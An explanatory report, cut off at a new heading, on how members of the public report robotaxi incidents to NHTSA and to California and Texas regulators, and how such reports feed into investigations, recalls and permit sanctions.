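# How the Public Helps Oversee Driverless Cars: Incident Reports, Feedback and Focus Groups

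## Why does the oversight of driverless cars need reports from the public?

A driverless car is a road vehicle that software steers, accelerates and brakes with no human ready at the wheel. Companies sell rides in these cars, called robotaxis, in more than a dozen American cities. Regulators must decide whether, where and under what conditions the cars may stay on the road, and they depend heavily on what the companies tell them. People who ride in the cars, wait behind them at junctions or live next to their depots have another kind of evidence, because they notice things that companies don't have to put in crash reports.

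### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale from SAE International, which writes engineering standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle safety regulator, uses the same scale in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes. A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system, known in plain terms as a driver assistance system, handles both, and the human driver must pay full attention the whole time. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system.

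At Level 3, the system does all the driving in some circumstances, and a human must take over when alerted. At Level 4, no human has to take over as long as the car stays within its limits, such as a mapped district or a type of weather. Level 5 would have no limits. Anything from Level 3 up is an automated driving system (ADS), and robotaxis are Level 4. A test car with an employee behind the wheel still has an ADS, because NHTSA classifies a prototype by what it will do once finished.

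Who sees a failure depends on whether the system is Level 2 or a higher level. If a Level 2 driver assistance system makes a mistake, the owner is at the wheel to see it, but the manufacturer may not hear about it. For an ADS, which is Level 3 or above, the company usually has recordings from cameras and other sensors, but there may be nobody in the car.

### Where robotaxis run

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and its markets from a couple to 15, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). CNN counted 13 operating areas in November, as reported in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The 500,000 figure is probably low by now, because Waymo announced it when it served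 only ten markets, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* shows. The company had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at around 50 million miles a quarter.

California publishes the most detail. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to count 1,528,823 Waymo rides there in September, or roughly 357,000 a week. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard. On those miles, only people outside the car could see it do something wrong.

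Other companies, including Tesla, Motional and Amazon's Zoox, are smaller but growing. In July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox the first federal exemption for a commercial robotaxi that does not meet all the standards written for ordinary cars, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, but Zoox still needs permission from each state, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). Robotaxis also carry passengers in China, where Baidu runs the best-known service. Waymo plans to expand to Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

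### Who the public is

Riders are the most obvious members of the public, and they have become more varied. Waymo now lets teenagers from 13 to 17 ride alone in eight areas of the United States, with a parent following the trip by text message. Owners matter mainly for driver assistance systems, because they bought the car and supervise it. The public also includes people who never chose to take part, such as pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and residents of streets where robotaxis wait between trips. Disabled people belong to all of these groups and also face failures that others don't, such as a car stopping where a wheelchair can't reach the door.

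Police officers and fire crews also report trouble with robotaxis. Their reports are a separate source of evidence because they report as officials, often through their own contacts with companies and agencies, and because an officer's account carries more weight than a passer-by's.

### What companies must report

NHTSA first issued the Standing General Order in 2021. Before then, according to its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency had few sources of timely information about crashes, and that information varied by manufacturer. The current version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, 106 by the agency's latest count, and does not require owners or riders to report crashes.

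A company's duty to report begins with a crash, which NHTSA defines as a physical impact that causes damage, injury or death, or allegedly does. The crash must happen on a public road in the United States, and the automated system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A car need not hit anything itself. If its braking or steering contributes to a collision between others, or if someone alleges that it did, the company has to count it as involved. What happens next depends on the harm and on the kind of system:

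| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Driver assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An air bag deploys | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
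| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA publishes the reports each month, but companies may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the car was inside its operating limits, and the narrative of what happened. The agency also removes the last six characters of the vehicle identification number (VIN) and the day of the month. Someone who was in a crash and wants to check the company's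 account may therefore have trouble finding the right entry, and the narrative may be blacked out. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely if ever be confidential.

The five days begin when the company receives "notice" of the crash, and NHTSA defines notice very broadly. A customer's phone call, a newspaper article or a lawsuit counts even if the company has not verified the claim, so a member of the public can start the five-day period.

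Sometimes nobody but the public will report a crash. NHTSA points out that many cars with driver assistance record little about a crash and send even less to the manufacturer, which may never learn of it unless the owner gets in touch. Consumer Reports cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates accidents, into two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance system, BlueCruise. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the investigators called.

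Ford collected data from its cars, but it had not designed its data programmes to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make any company that can monitor its vehicles responsible for finding crashes. NHTSA declined in May 2026, in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and kept its definition of notice because it already covers information from any source. It does, but it obliges a company to act only on information it receives, whereas Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to look for crashes.

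A company may also report a crash late even when it has the data. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA said it had found many reports submitted several months or more after the crashes, and was checking whether Tesla had complied with the order.

In the same notice of May 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting reports under the order for another three years, left the June 2025 requirements unchanged, and said it plans to turn them into a permanent regulation. It expects about 5,425 reports of ADS crashes a year and 3,704 of crashes with driver assistance.

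### What crash reports leave out

All of those reports follow an impact. If a robotaxi frightens people, breaks the law or stops traffic without touching anything, the order does not require the company to report it to NHTSA.

Federal crash data can leave out near misses, dangerous events that end without a collision. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its recent encounters with such zones involved no injuries or collisions. These encounters would not have appeared in the federal data, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged the pattern an "imminent hazard to public safety." On November 11 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, one of the toughest measures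 a state has taken against the company. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

Illegal manoeuvres can stay out of the data in the same way. On November 6 a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video spread on social media. Dnistran writes in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that the patrol was slowing traffic so that debris could be cleared, and that the incident was unrelated to the ban. But Kelety reports that the department's spokesman named it as one of two incidents that the ban followed. The formal finding mentions only construction zones.

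Driverless cars that block streets have drawn federal attention even when they don't crash. In July 2026, according to Land Line, NHTSA raised concerns with developers about cars that get in the way of firefighters and other first responders. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may delay help by several minutes without damaging either vehicle.

Noise is a smaller problem, except for people who live near it. If robotaxis honk at one another in a parking lot at four in the morning, the neighbours hear it, but the crash database doesn't record it. The database also omits failed service to disabled riders. For example, a car might stop across a busy road from a blind passenger, wait a few minutes and drive off, leaving the passenger on the pavement without any crash to record.

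The company will often know about such events from the robotaxi's own recordings, but the car may not have marked the moment as a failure. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted by WFTV, says that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway and still, many times, "can't understand context". A system that can't identify why police cars are driving slowly side by side may well log the attempt to pass them as ordinary overtaking. Even when the company does recognise the failure, the federal order doesn't require the company to report it.

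NHTSA considered requiring reports of near misses in its 2026 notice but decided against it, because reports of events without an impact would add to the companies' burden. That reasoning has some merit, because the agency wanted a definition of "crash" that leaves companies few judgment calls, and deciding what was "nearly a crash" would take many. A robotaxi brakes for someone stepping off a kerb many times a day, for example. The public seems to want more reporting than NHTSA requires, though. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions "or other incidents that jeopardize safety".

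The gap matters more as crashes get rarer. El Español reports that, by Waymo's own comparison, its cars have 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At that rate, a regulator that learned only from crashes with injuries would have a new one to study about every 1.5 million miles. Complaints can also rise while collisions fall, as Hubbard found in California, where Waymo's collisions dropped from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third.

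NHTSA does not treat crash reports as enough on their own. It says it also uses consumer complaints and media coverage to decide whether to open a defect investigation, its formal inquiry into whether a vehicle has a safety defect. An investigation can lead to a recall, which for an ADS is often a software update.

### Reporting, feedback and advice

People who want a say in how driverless cars behave can do three quite different things, and it is easy to run them together.

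Members of the public can report an event, such as a car running a red light at a particular junction at nine on Tuesday. The company's recordings will often show whether the report is true. A report like this to a regulator is called a complaint, and NHTSA files the ones it receives as Vehicle Owner Questionnaires. City residents may instead call 311, the non-emergency line in many American cities.

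Members of the public can give feedback on a service. For example, a rider might tell the company that the app is hard to use with a screen reader, or that the pickup point is always on the wrong side of the road. People can give feedback even if nobody has broken a rule, and the company doesn't have to act on it.

Members of the public can also advise on future decisions, such as whether robotaxis should serve the airport. Such decisions depend heavily on what people value and what risks they will accept, which recordings can't show. Researchers and officials collect these views in focus groups, which are moderated discussions among a few recruited people, and in public dialogues, where recruited citizens hear evidence, deliberate and give their conclusions to the decision-makers.

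Whether a rider's message counts as a report or as feedback has legal consequences. If she tells the company that the car hit a cyclist, the order gives it five days to report the crash, but the order requires nothing if she says the car missed the cyclist by a hand's width. The company may then treat her message as ordinary feedback, like a comment about legroom.

Advice has a different weakness: few people offer it unasked. NHTSA's 2026 call for comments on the Standing General Order was open to everyone in the country but drew only fourteen. Companies, state agencies and other organisations wrote nine of them, and two individuals wrote the other five, with one man writing four.

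## How does a complaint to the US federal regulator lead to a recall?

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA about a robotaxi that runs a red light and hits nobody, but anyone who saw it can file a complaint. NHTSA's staff read each complaint, publish it without the sender's name and decide whether the problem deserves a formal investigation, which can end in a recall. The agency designed this process for people complaining about cars they own. It suits a Tesla owner whose driver assistance system brakes for no reason, but in 2023 it barely worked for a pedestrian nearly hit by a robotaxi.

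### Filing a complaint

People can complain on NHTSA's website, by phone or by post. According to NHTSA's (2019) privacy notice about its complaint records, an operator types phone complaints into an electronic form. Other people write letters, sometimes through their member of Congress. NHTSA received about 1,500 such letters a year at the time and could also turn them into complaints. Staff put every complaint into the same format, the Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, and keep any photos, videos, police reports or repair invoices with it.

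NHTSA expects its complaint questionnaire to take about ten minutes. It covers the person's name and address, the product, the failed component and the incident. Consumer Reports advises owners to describe the failure in the first sentence if they can, then recount in order what they did and how the car responded, including the speed and how hard they braked. Someone with two different problems should file two complaints so that NHTSA doesn't overlook one. Consumer Reports also recommends including the mileage, any maintenance records and the VIN.

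Owners can find this information in the glove box, but a cyclist who has just swerved around a robotaxi doesn't have it and can only guess which component failed.

### How the form shut out bystanders

An older version of NHTSA's complaint page stressed the importance of the VIN but did not require it. By the autumn of 2023, the online form for vehicle complaints required it.

In October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. California ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the road, and NHTSA opened an investigation into four incidents in which the company's cars had hit pedestrians or come close. For two of the four, the agency relied on videos that people had posted on Reddit. One person who posted a video wrote that a Cruise car had gone through a stop sign and nearly run over two mothers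 and their children. NHTSA's investigators wrote that they did not know how many such incidents there had been.

Emails from the mayor's office, obtained by a journalist for 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*, give part of the reason. City officials had met NHTSA staff to ask how residents should report driverless cars. Julia Friedlander, who managed automated driving policy at the city's transport agency, told colleagues afterwards that people had to enter a VIN "in order to get through the logic of the form". She wrote that the public had no access to robotaxis' VINs. The number is on a small plate at the base of the windscreen, so a pedestrian might be able to read it on a parked car, but hardly on one that has just driven through a crossing. People could call the telephone hotline instead, but Friedlander thought few would.

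NHTSA's staff told the city that they were working to drop the VIN requirement. In the meantime, they would accept complaints about driverless cars through the form for "other vehicle related equipment", on which the VIN was optional. But NHTSA described that form as being for items such as bike racks, motorcycle helmets and floor mats, and told anyone complaining about a vehicle to use the vehicle form instead. A pedestrian who followed those instructions would have returned to the form she couldn't complete without a VIN.

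The emails don't show how many people gave up. Cruise had to report collisions under the Standing General Order, so the reports NHTSA never received were probably mostly about near misses and illegal driving, for which it had no other regular source. NHTSA did see the two Reddit videos, but only because somebody had filmed the cars and posted the clips where an investigator would find them.

San Francisco officials also did not know the details of one of the four incidents, in which a Cruise car hit a pedestrian who then needed medical attention. NHTSA had redacted the information it released about that incident. The agency proposed regular meetings with the city to discuss pedestrians and the fire department's encounters with driverless cars.

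### Forms for driverless cars and for first responders

NHTSA introduced a separate Automated Vehicle Complaint Form sometime between November 2023, when 404 Media found that complaints still required a VIN, and July 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was already sending people to the new form. The DMV's page *Report an Autonomous Vehicle Incident or Safety Concern* is for anyone with experience of driverless cars on the state's public roads, and it recommends the federal form for safety complaints without limiting it to owners or riders. Bystanders now at least have an obvious place to complain, which they lacked in 2023.

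They can still phone NHTSA. It staffs its hotline in English and Spanish on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern time, so the hotline closes at 5 p.m. in San Francisco.

The most useful details a bystander can give are those that help the company find the moment in its recordings. The City of San Francisco's *Report autonomous vehicle feedback and incidents* covers reports to the city but also refers residents to NHTSA. It suggests giving the time and place, the people and vehicles involved, the company's name and any photos or videos. Someone who doesn't know the company can describe the car or give its licence plate.

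For a robotaxi, these details can probably replace a VIN for most purposes, because the operator should know which of its cars was at a given junction at a given minute. They may even be more useful, because a VIN identifies the car as it left the factory, and the fault may lie in the software version it was running that day.

Police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews have their own form, called First Responder Incident Advanced Reporting (FRIAR). NHTSA created it for reporting crashes and injuries that a vehicle defect may have caused, and it is separate from the Vehicle Owner Questionnaires. In a notice of April 2024, NHTSA estimated that it would receive ten FRIAR reports a year.

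Driverless cars gave first responders more problems to report, including the obstructions that NHTSA raised with developers in July 2026. Gomez (2026) reports in *The Washington Update*, a newsletter of the International Association of Fire Chiefs, that NHTSA also began letting responders use FRIAR to report concerns they witness on duty about automated vehicles.

Responders can fill in the form on a phone without giving their names, according to the National Volunteer Fire Council's notice *Help Improve Vehicle Safety with New NHTSA Reporting Form*. Staff who answer 911 calls can use it too. For off-duty incidents, they all use the ordinary complaint forms. Anonymity may encourage firefighters to report, but it may also leave investigators with nobody to call with questions.

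### What the public and the company can see

NHTSA removes personal details from a complaint before posting it in a searchable public database. As with crash reports, it also removes the last six characters of the VIN, leaving the eleven that give the make, model, model year, factory and similar attributes. The last six identify the individual car, and someone with access to public records could use them to find its owner. Removing them is a sensible precaution for a family car, but it doesn't protect anyone's privacy when a robotaxi company owns the car.

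NHTSA may share the full complaint with the manufacturer, including contact details and the complete VIN. It used to do so only after it had opened a formal investigation or the manufacturer had begun a recall, but since 2019 it has been able to share complaints as soon as practicable after they arrive. Manufacturers need the complete VIN to look up how they built a particular car and what repairs it has had.

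Complainants can opt out by ticking a box on the form or telling the hotline operator, but people who write letters can't. The opt-out lasts only until NHTSA opens an investigation or a recall takes place. A pedestrian who would rather not give her name to a robotaxi company loses little by opting out, because the company can still read the public version of her complaint and can probably find the trip if she has given the time and place.

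NHTSA may also send complaints to other federal bodies, such as the National Transportation Safety Board for its crash investigations, or the Federal Trade Commission when a complaint suggests deceptive business practices.

NHTSA sends the complainant a confirmation with a reference number that they can quote in later calls. After that, the complainant often hears nothing. An investigator may get in touch if the complaint leaves out something important, but NHTSA warns that it has limited resources and cannot respond to everyone.

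### Screening

According to a flow chart published by NHTSA, technical staff review every complaint. They first decide whether it raises a safety issue. If it does, they may contact the sender or pass the complaint on for a fuller analysis of how severe the hazard is, how likely it is to occur and how many vehicles could have it. The agency then opens an investigation, monitors a recall the manufacturer is already carrying out, or keeps watching the problem.

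In April 2019 NHTSA put the number of complaints it receives at about 70,000 a year. A notice it published in February 2023 gave an average of 58,350 a year, or 160 a day, for January 2018 to December 2020. The figures differ although the periods overlap, perhaps because people drove less in 2020. Both are well above the 47,256 that NHTSA had used in an earlier estimate. Both figures include complaints about every kind of vehicle, as well as tyres and child seats, and predate most of the growth in robotaxi services.

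NHTSA did not state in the 2023 notice how many people screen complaints. If reading each complaint took as long as NHTSA expects the sender to spend writing it, the reading would take 9,725 hours a year, which is full-time work for about five people. This estimate does not include time spent phoning complainants, watching videos or comparing cases.

No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. In a fact sheet on truck safety, NHTSA explains that the threshold depends on how many vehicles are on the road and how serious the consequences are, and that a single complaint is sometimes enough. If a model has a million cars on the road, ten complaints are one per 100,000 vehicles and might reflect ordinary wear, whereas ten complaints about a fleet of 1,000 are one per 100. Severity can matter more than the complaint rate, because waiting for ten reports of steering that fails on the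 freeway would put people in danger.

Comparing the number of complaints with the size of the fleet works less well for driverless cars. A mechanical fault may affect only the cars with a badly made part, but robotaxis that run the same software may all make the same mistake in the same situation. One well-documented complaint about a car that drove past a stopped school bus could therefore be evidence of a fault in every car in the fleet. The mistake could also have resulted from a rare combination of glare and a badly parked lorry, and the screener can't tell which without data from the company.

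NHTSA has a good deal of discretion because there is no threshold for acting on complaints. It can act on one frightening video or leave fifty complaints in the database under "continue to monitor", which is one of the outcomes on its flow chart. The people who sent those complaints have no way of knowing how close they came to prompting action.

### Defect petitions

Unlike a complaint, a defect petition requires NHTSA to respond. Federal law allows any interested person to file one, which in practice means anyone. The petitioner doesn't have to own the vehicle, ride in it or have been injured.

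NHTSA's regulations set few formal conditions for a petition. The petitioner must write in English, put the word "petition" in the heading and supply a name and address. The petition must also state the facts that the petitioner believes make an order to the manufacturer necessary, and briefly describe that order. Stating those facts can be hard for outsiders because they can't see the company's data. But petitioners don't have to provide a vehicle identification number, so they can base a petition entirely on what people saw in the street.

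NHTSA has 120 days from the day it receives the petition to grant or deny it, even if it opens a file later. A current petition concerns Tesla robotaxis that allegedly speed in school zones. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, which relays reporting by Electrek, the agency received the petition on September 23, 2026, with three social media videos as evidence. NHTSA opened its file 16 days later, on October 9, but the deadline is still 120 days from receipt, around January 21, 2027.

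Officials use those days to compare the petitioner's claims with the information NHTSA already has, including other people's complaints. If they grant the petition, NHTSA opens a defect investigation, which may or may not lead to a recall. If they deny it, NHTSA must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Even a denial can help the petitioner, because engineers, journalists and other road users can then look for flaws in the agency's reasoning. NHTSA doesn't have to publish an explanation when screeners set aside an ordinary complaint.

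### From investigation to recall

NHTSA gives each inquiry a code, such as DP26010 for the school-zone petition. The letters show the kind of inquiry and the first two digits show the year. Five kinds matter most for driverless cars:

| Code | Name | What NHTSA is trying to decide |
|---|---|---|
| DP | Defect petition | Whether to open the investigation that someone has requested |
| PE | Preliminary evaluation | Whether there are enough signs of a defect to continue |
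| EA | Engineering analysis | Whether there is a defect, and which vehicles have it |
| RQ | Recall query | Whether an earlier recall covered the right vehicles and fixed the problem |
| AQ | Audit query | Whether a company has met its legal duties, such as reporting crashes |

When NHTSA opens an inquiry, it publishes a short notice that lists the staff responsible and the vehicles concerned, estimates how many vehicles there are and describes the problem. A line headed "Prompted By" gives the origin of the inquiry. For example, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) has "Public Information" on that line. It is the notice of an audit that began on the day Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service. The audit concerns Tesla's technical basis for certifying that a car without a steering wheel or pedals meets federal safety standards, so it is not a defect investigation, but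 the notice has the same layout as one for a defect investigation.

That line is a good place to start tracing the effect of public reports, but it gives little detail. "Public information" might mean a news article, a company announcement or a stranger's video. The description underneath is often more helpful, and notices of defect investigations usually also give the number of complaints, crashes, injuries and deaths that NHTSA knows of.

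A defect investigation normally begins with a preliminary evaluation. Investigators write to the manufacturer and ask for its records of the problem, which may include customer complaints, crash reports, warranty claims and any changes to the design. For a driverless car, they can also ask for video and software records. They can then compare a complaint with evidence that its sender didn't have. For example, a resident may know only that the car didn't stop, but the company's logs may show whether its software detected the person in front of it.

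NHTSA can close the evaluation if the records don't suggest a defect, or if the manufacturer has agreed to a recall. Otherwise it can upgrade the case to an engineering analysis. Investigators then look more closely at the cause and at which vehicles have the problem. They may inspect cars, run tests and request more data. If they conclude that a safety defect exists, NHTSA asks the manufacturer to recall the vehicles.

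Manufacturers often start recalls voluntarily, sometimes before any investigation and sometimes under pressure from one. Once a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. If a manufacturer disagrees with the agency and refuses to recall its vehicles, NHTSA must make a formal decision, hear the manufacturer's side and issue an order, which the manufacturer can fight in court. NHTSA has used complaints as evidence to prove to manufacturers and to a court that a defect existed.

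For a recall, the manufacturer or NHTSA must determine that the vehicle poses an unreasonable safety risk or fails to meet minimum safety standards, according to NHTSA's website. No one needs to have been hurt. A pattern of near misses could meet this test, so complaints about them are worth filing.

After announcing a recall, the manufacturer must notify owners and, at no charge to them, repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price less depreciation. For ordinary cars, this can take months of letters and dealer visits. A robotaxi company usually owns its cars, so it can send new software to the whole fleet and may finish before the public hears of the recall.

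New software can fail to fix a fault, or fix it at one kind of junction but not another, so NHTSA also uses complaints to check whether recalls have worked. If a resident sees a robotaxi pass a stopped school bus a month after the company recalled its fleet for the same behavior, her complaint is evidence that the repair was inadequate, and NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate.

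## What can a US state or city do with a report?

NHTSA can press a manufacturer to recall faulty cars, but each state decides which companies may run a robotaxi service there. A state can do much more with a report if the company holds a state permit that can be taken away. Hawaii, California, Nevada, Arizona, Texas and Arkansas require companies to get state permission to test or operate automated vehicles, according to KANW's *Advocates urge New Mexico lawmakers to enact stricter regulations* (2026). In New Mexico, a company can test driverless vehicles if it gives the state's transport department five days' notice and the vehicles obey traffic law. A resident there could report a near miss to the department, but the department would have no permit to suspend.

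Cities usually have less power than states. California and Texas, where robotaxis are most common, both allow only the state to regulate driverless cars. San Francisco and Austin still collect reports from residents.

### California's two regulators

A company that wants to charge for driverless rides in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV issues permits for the driving itself, in three categories: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. A pedestrian who saw a car run a red light would go to the DMV first, and a rider with a complaint about the trip would go to the CPUC, though either can write to both. The City of San Francisco tells residents that the CPUC takes comments as well as complaints, so they don't have to allege that the company broke a rule.

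The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Incident Form* is much easier for bystanders to use than the federal form was in 2023. Anyone who lacks a required detail can type "unknown". People can also leave out their names, though the DMV warns that it may then be unable to contact them or investigate further. That could matter a lot if a witness gives the wrong intersection and nobody can call her to check.

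The California DMV's reporting form doesn't commit the agency to reply by any date. The reporting page links to the collision reports that manufacturers file, but not to reports from the public, so a witness can't easily find out whether other people have seen the same thing at the same crossing.

Once the DMV is convinced there is a problem, it can use its strong powers before anyone is hurt, as it did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. It is much harder to tell how much weight the DMV gives to a single report from a pedestrian.

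In 2024 California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 3061, by Matt Haney of San Francisco, which would have let the public file incident reports with the DMV and required companies to report more than collisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The DMV accepts reports from the public today without the bill, but an agency can change or withdraw a voluntary service more easily than one required by statute.

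Newsom signed another bill, AB 1777, the same month. Police ordinarily give a traffic ticket to the driver, but a driverless car has no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, an officer who believes that a driverless car has broken a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, but it gives the DMV an official record to consider when it reviews the company's permit.

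Only police officers can issue these notices. A pedestrian can tell the police what she saw, but an officer who wasn't there may be reluctant to issue one on her word, so the new law mostly helps with violations that the police see for themselves.

### AV Watch

Some researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, think the official forms are still too demanding for passers-by. Their website, AV Watch, is for people who have just seen a driverless car do something wrong, and the researchers say a report takes less than 30 seconds. A report must include what happened, the place and time, and what kind of road user the person was. The company's name, further details and contact information are optional. The researchers say they send every report to the DMV's autonomous vehicle programme, and they also show reports from the community on the site.

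The site shows the reports, so residents and journalists can look for patterns themselves, which they can't do on the DMV's own page. People can file a report quickly, but one without a company, a description or a phone number gives the DMV little to investigate. The site is probably more useful for showing that many people have had trouble at one junction than for proving what one car did there.

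### The Texas complaint process

Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, any company that carries passengers or goods in vehicles without a human driver has needed an authorisation from the Texas DMV since May 28, 2026. The department announced a public complaint process a few days later, in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

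Getting an authorisation in Texas is easy. The company fills in an online form, confirms that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews, and acknowledges a statement that, among other things, its vehicles have a recording device, can obey traffic law and can reach a safe state if the driving system fails. The authorisation is free and never expires. At a meeting of the department's advisory committee in June 2026, an official said that companies did not have to submit any documents. Because Texas checks so little in advance, it depends heavily on complaints and the police to learn which cars are dangerous.

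The state's complaint process covers only companies that hold authorisations, which privately owned cars in personal use don't need. Tesla plans to start selling its Cybercab to private buyers in January 2027, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The process could then cover a Cybercab that carries paying passengers but not an identical one on the same street that its owner drives to work in.

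#### The serious-injury threshold

The Texas DMV will rarely act on a complaint unless the car's operation "has resulted, or is likely to result," in serious bodily injury. The DMV uses the state penal code's definition of serious bodily injury, which covers injuries that cause death, a substantial risk of death, serious permanent disfigurement, or prolonged loss of the use of a limb or organ.

The words "is likely to result" mean that a near miss can count. For example, a robotaxi that drives the wrong way along a fast road could meet the standard before it hits anyone. But the same words exclude most of what annoys people about robotaxis, such as honking, blocked driveways and cars that stop in the wrong place. The department must also find that the vehicle "is not in safe operational condition", so a bad outcome may not be enough on its own.

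Obstruction of emergency crews is a difficult case. *More robotaxi safety issues*, a post on the Texas politics blog Off the Kuff that quotes a newspaper investigation, describes the response to a mass shooting in downtown Austin on March 1, 2026. As many as five driverless cars froze near the scene as responders arrived. One sat across the road for almost a minute before a police officer climbed in and moved it. Anyone complaining about that car would have had to persuade the department that serious injury was likely, even though the county's ambulance service said the delay had not affected any patient. The question never arose because the complaint process opened nearly three months later.

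#### What a complaint must include

Complainants in Texas have to provide more information than those in California. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles asks for the time, date and location, and something that identifies the vehicle, such as its licence plate. Without these details, it may close the case because it can't investigate properly. A plate is easier to read from the pavement than a VIN, but it can still be hard to read at night or from a bicycle.

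People must also enter the company's name, address, phone number and email, as well as their own, according to a news story quoted in Off the Kuff's *How to file a robotaxi complaint in Texas*. The company's details are on the state's operator search page. Reporting is harder in Austin than in San Francisco for a witness who would rather not give her name or can't tell which company's car she saw.

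#### From complaint to sanction

Staff redirect complaints about things the programme doesn't cover, such as car dealers. If a complaint concerns a driverless vehicle, they can ask the company for information that would support or weaken the allegation. This gives reporting to the agency an advantage over complaining directly to the company, because the request comes from the agency that controls the company's authorisation.

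If the department concludes that the vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, it follows the steps set out in the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*:

1. The department notifies the company of the action it intends to take and gives it a set period to correct the problem.
2. If the company doesn't certify that it has corrected the problem, the department issues a decision to restrict, suspend, cancel or revoke the authorisation.
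3. The company has 10 days to ask the department to review the decision. If it doesn't ask, the decision becomes final on the 11th day. If it does, the result of the review is final. The sanction takes effect on the day the decision becomes final.
4. The company then has another 10 days to request a hearing before the State Office of Administrative Hearings, a separate agency. The department must forward the request within 10 days, and the hearing must take place within 60 days after that. If it doesn't, the company gets its authorisation back at once.

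The first step probably matters most, because a robotaxi company can often change its software within days, certify that it has fixed the problem and avoid a sanction. That may be good for pedestrians if the fix works. But the steps do not involve the person who complained or include a state test of the new software.

A company that challenges a sanction could wait up to 80 days for a hearing after the decision becomes final, and the sanction would stay in force during the wait. This gives the company a strong reason to fix the problem during the correction period.

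#### What Texas has done so far

Texas does not appear to have published the number of complaints it has received, or to have announced any sanction over one. According to the transcript of the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicle Regulation Advisory Committee Board Meeting* (2026), Corrie Thompson, the department's enforcement director, told the committee on June 29 that complaints were coming in and her staff were evaluating them, but she gave no figure. The public may not learn much for a while, because the department doesn't release details of pending cases. Thompson said a case would appear on the department's website after it closed if the department had revoked, suspended, cancelled or restricted the authorisation.

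The news story about the complaint form says people can look up a company's complaint history on the operator search page. But Thompson's account suggests that a company with dozens of open complaints, or dozens that the department closed without a sanction, could look the same there as a company with none.

Katie Carmichael, a committee member who works for the driverless truck company Waabi, worried instead that the department would publish a raw total that included complaints outside its jurisdiction or too weak to act on. Thompson replied that the department's annual reports show where complaints came from and how each case closed, such as with no violation or insufficient evidence. If Texas published those categories for driverless vehicles, it would address Carmichael's concern and give the public much more information than a list of sanctions.

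The Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), a comment from a free-market think tank to a state senate committee, argued in August that three months was too short to judge the new system. It said the department's reviews of complaints would be especially valuable for judging it later. That seems right, but the fleet is growing quickly in the meantime. In late June, 16 companies held authorisations covering 1,457 vehicles. By November, Tesla alone had more than 1,500 registered in the state, up from 42 in May, Texas Public Radio reported.

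### Why cities collect reports about cars they can't regulate

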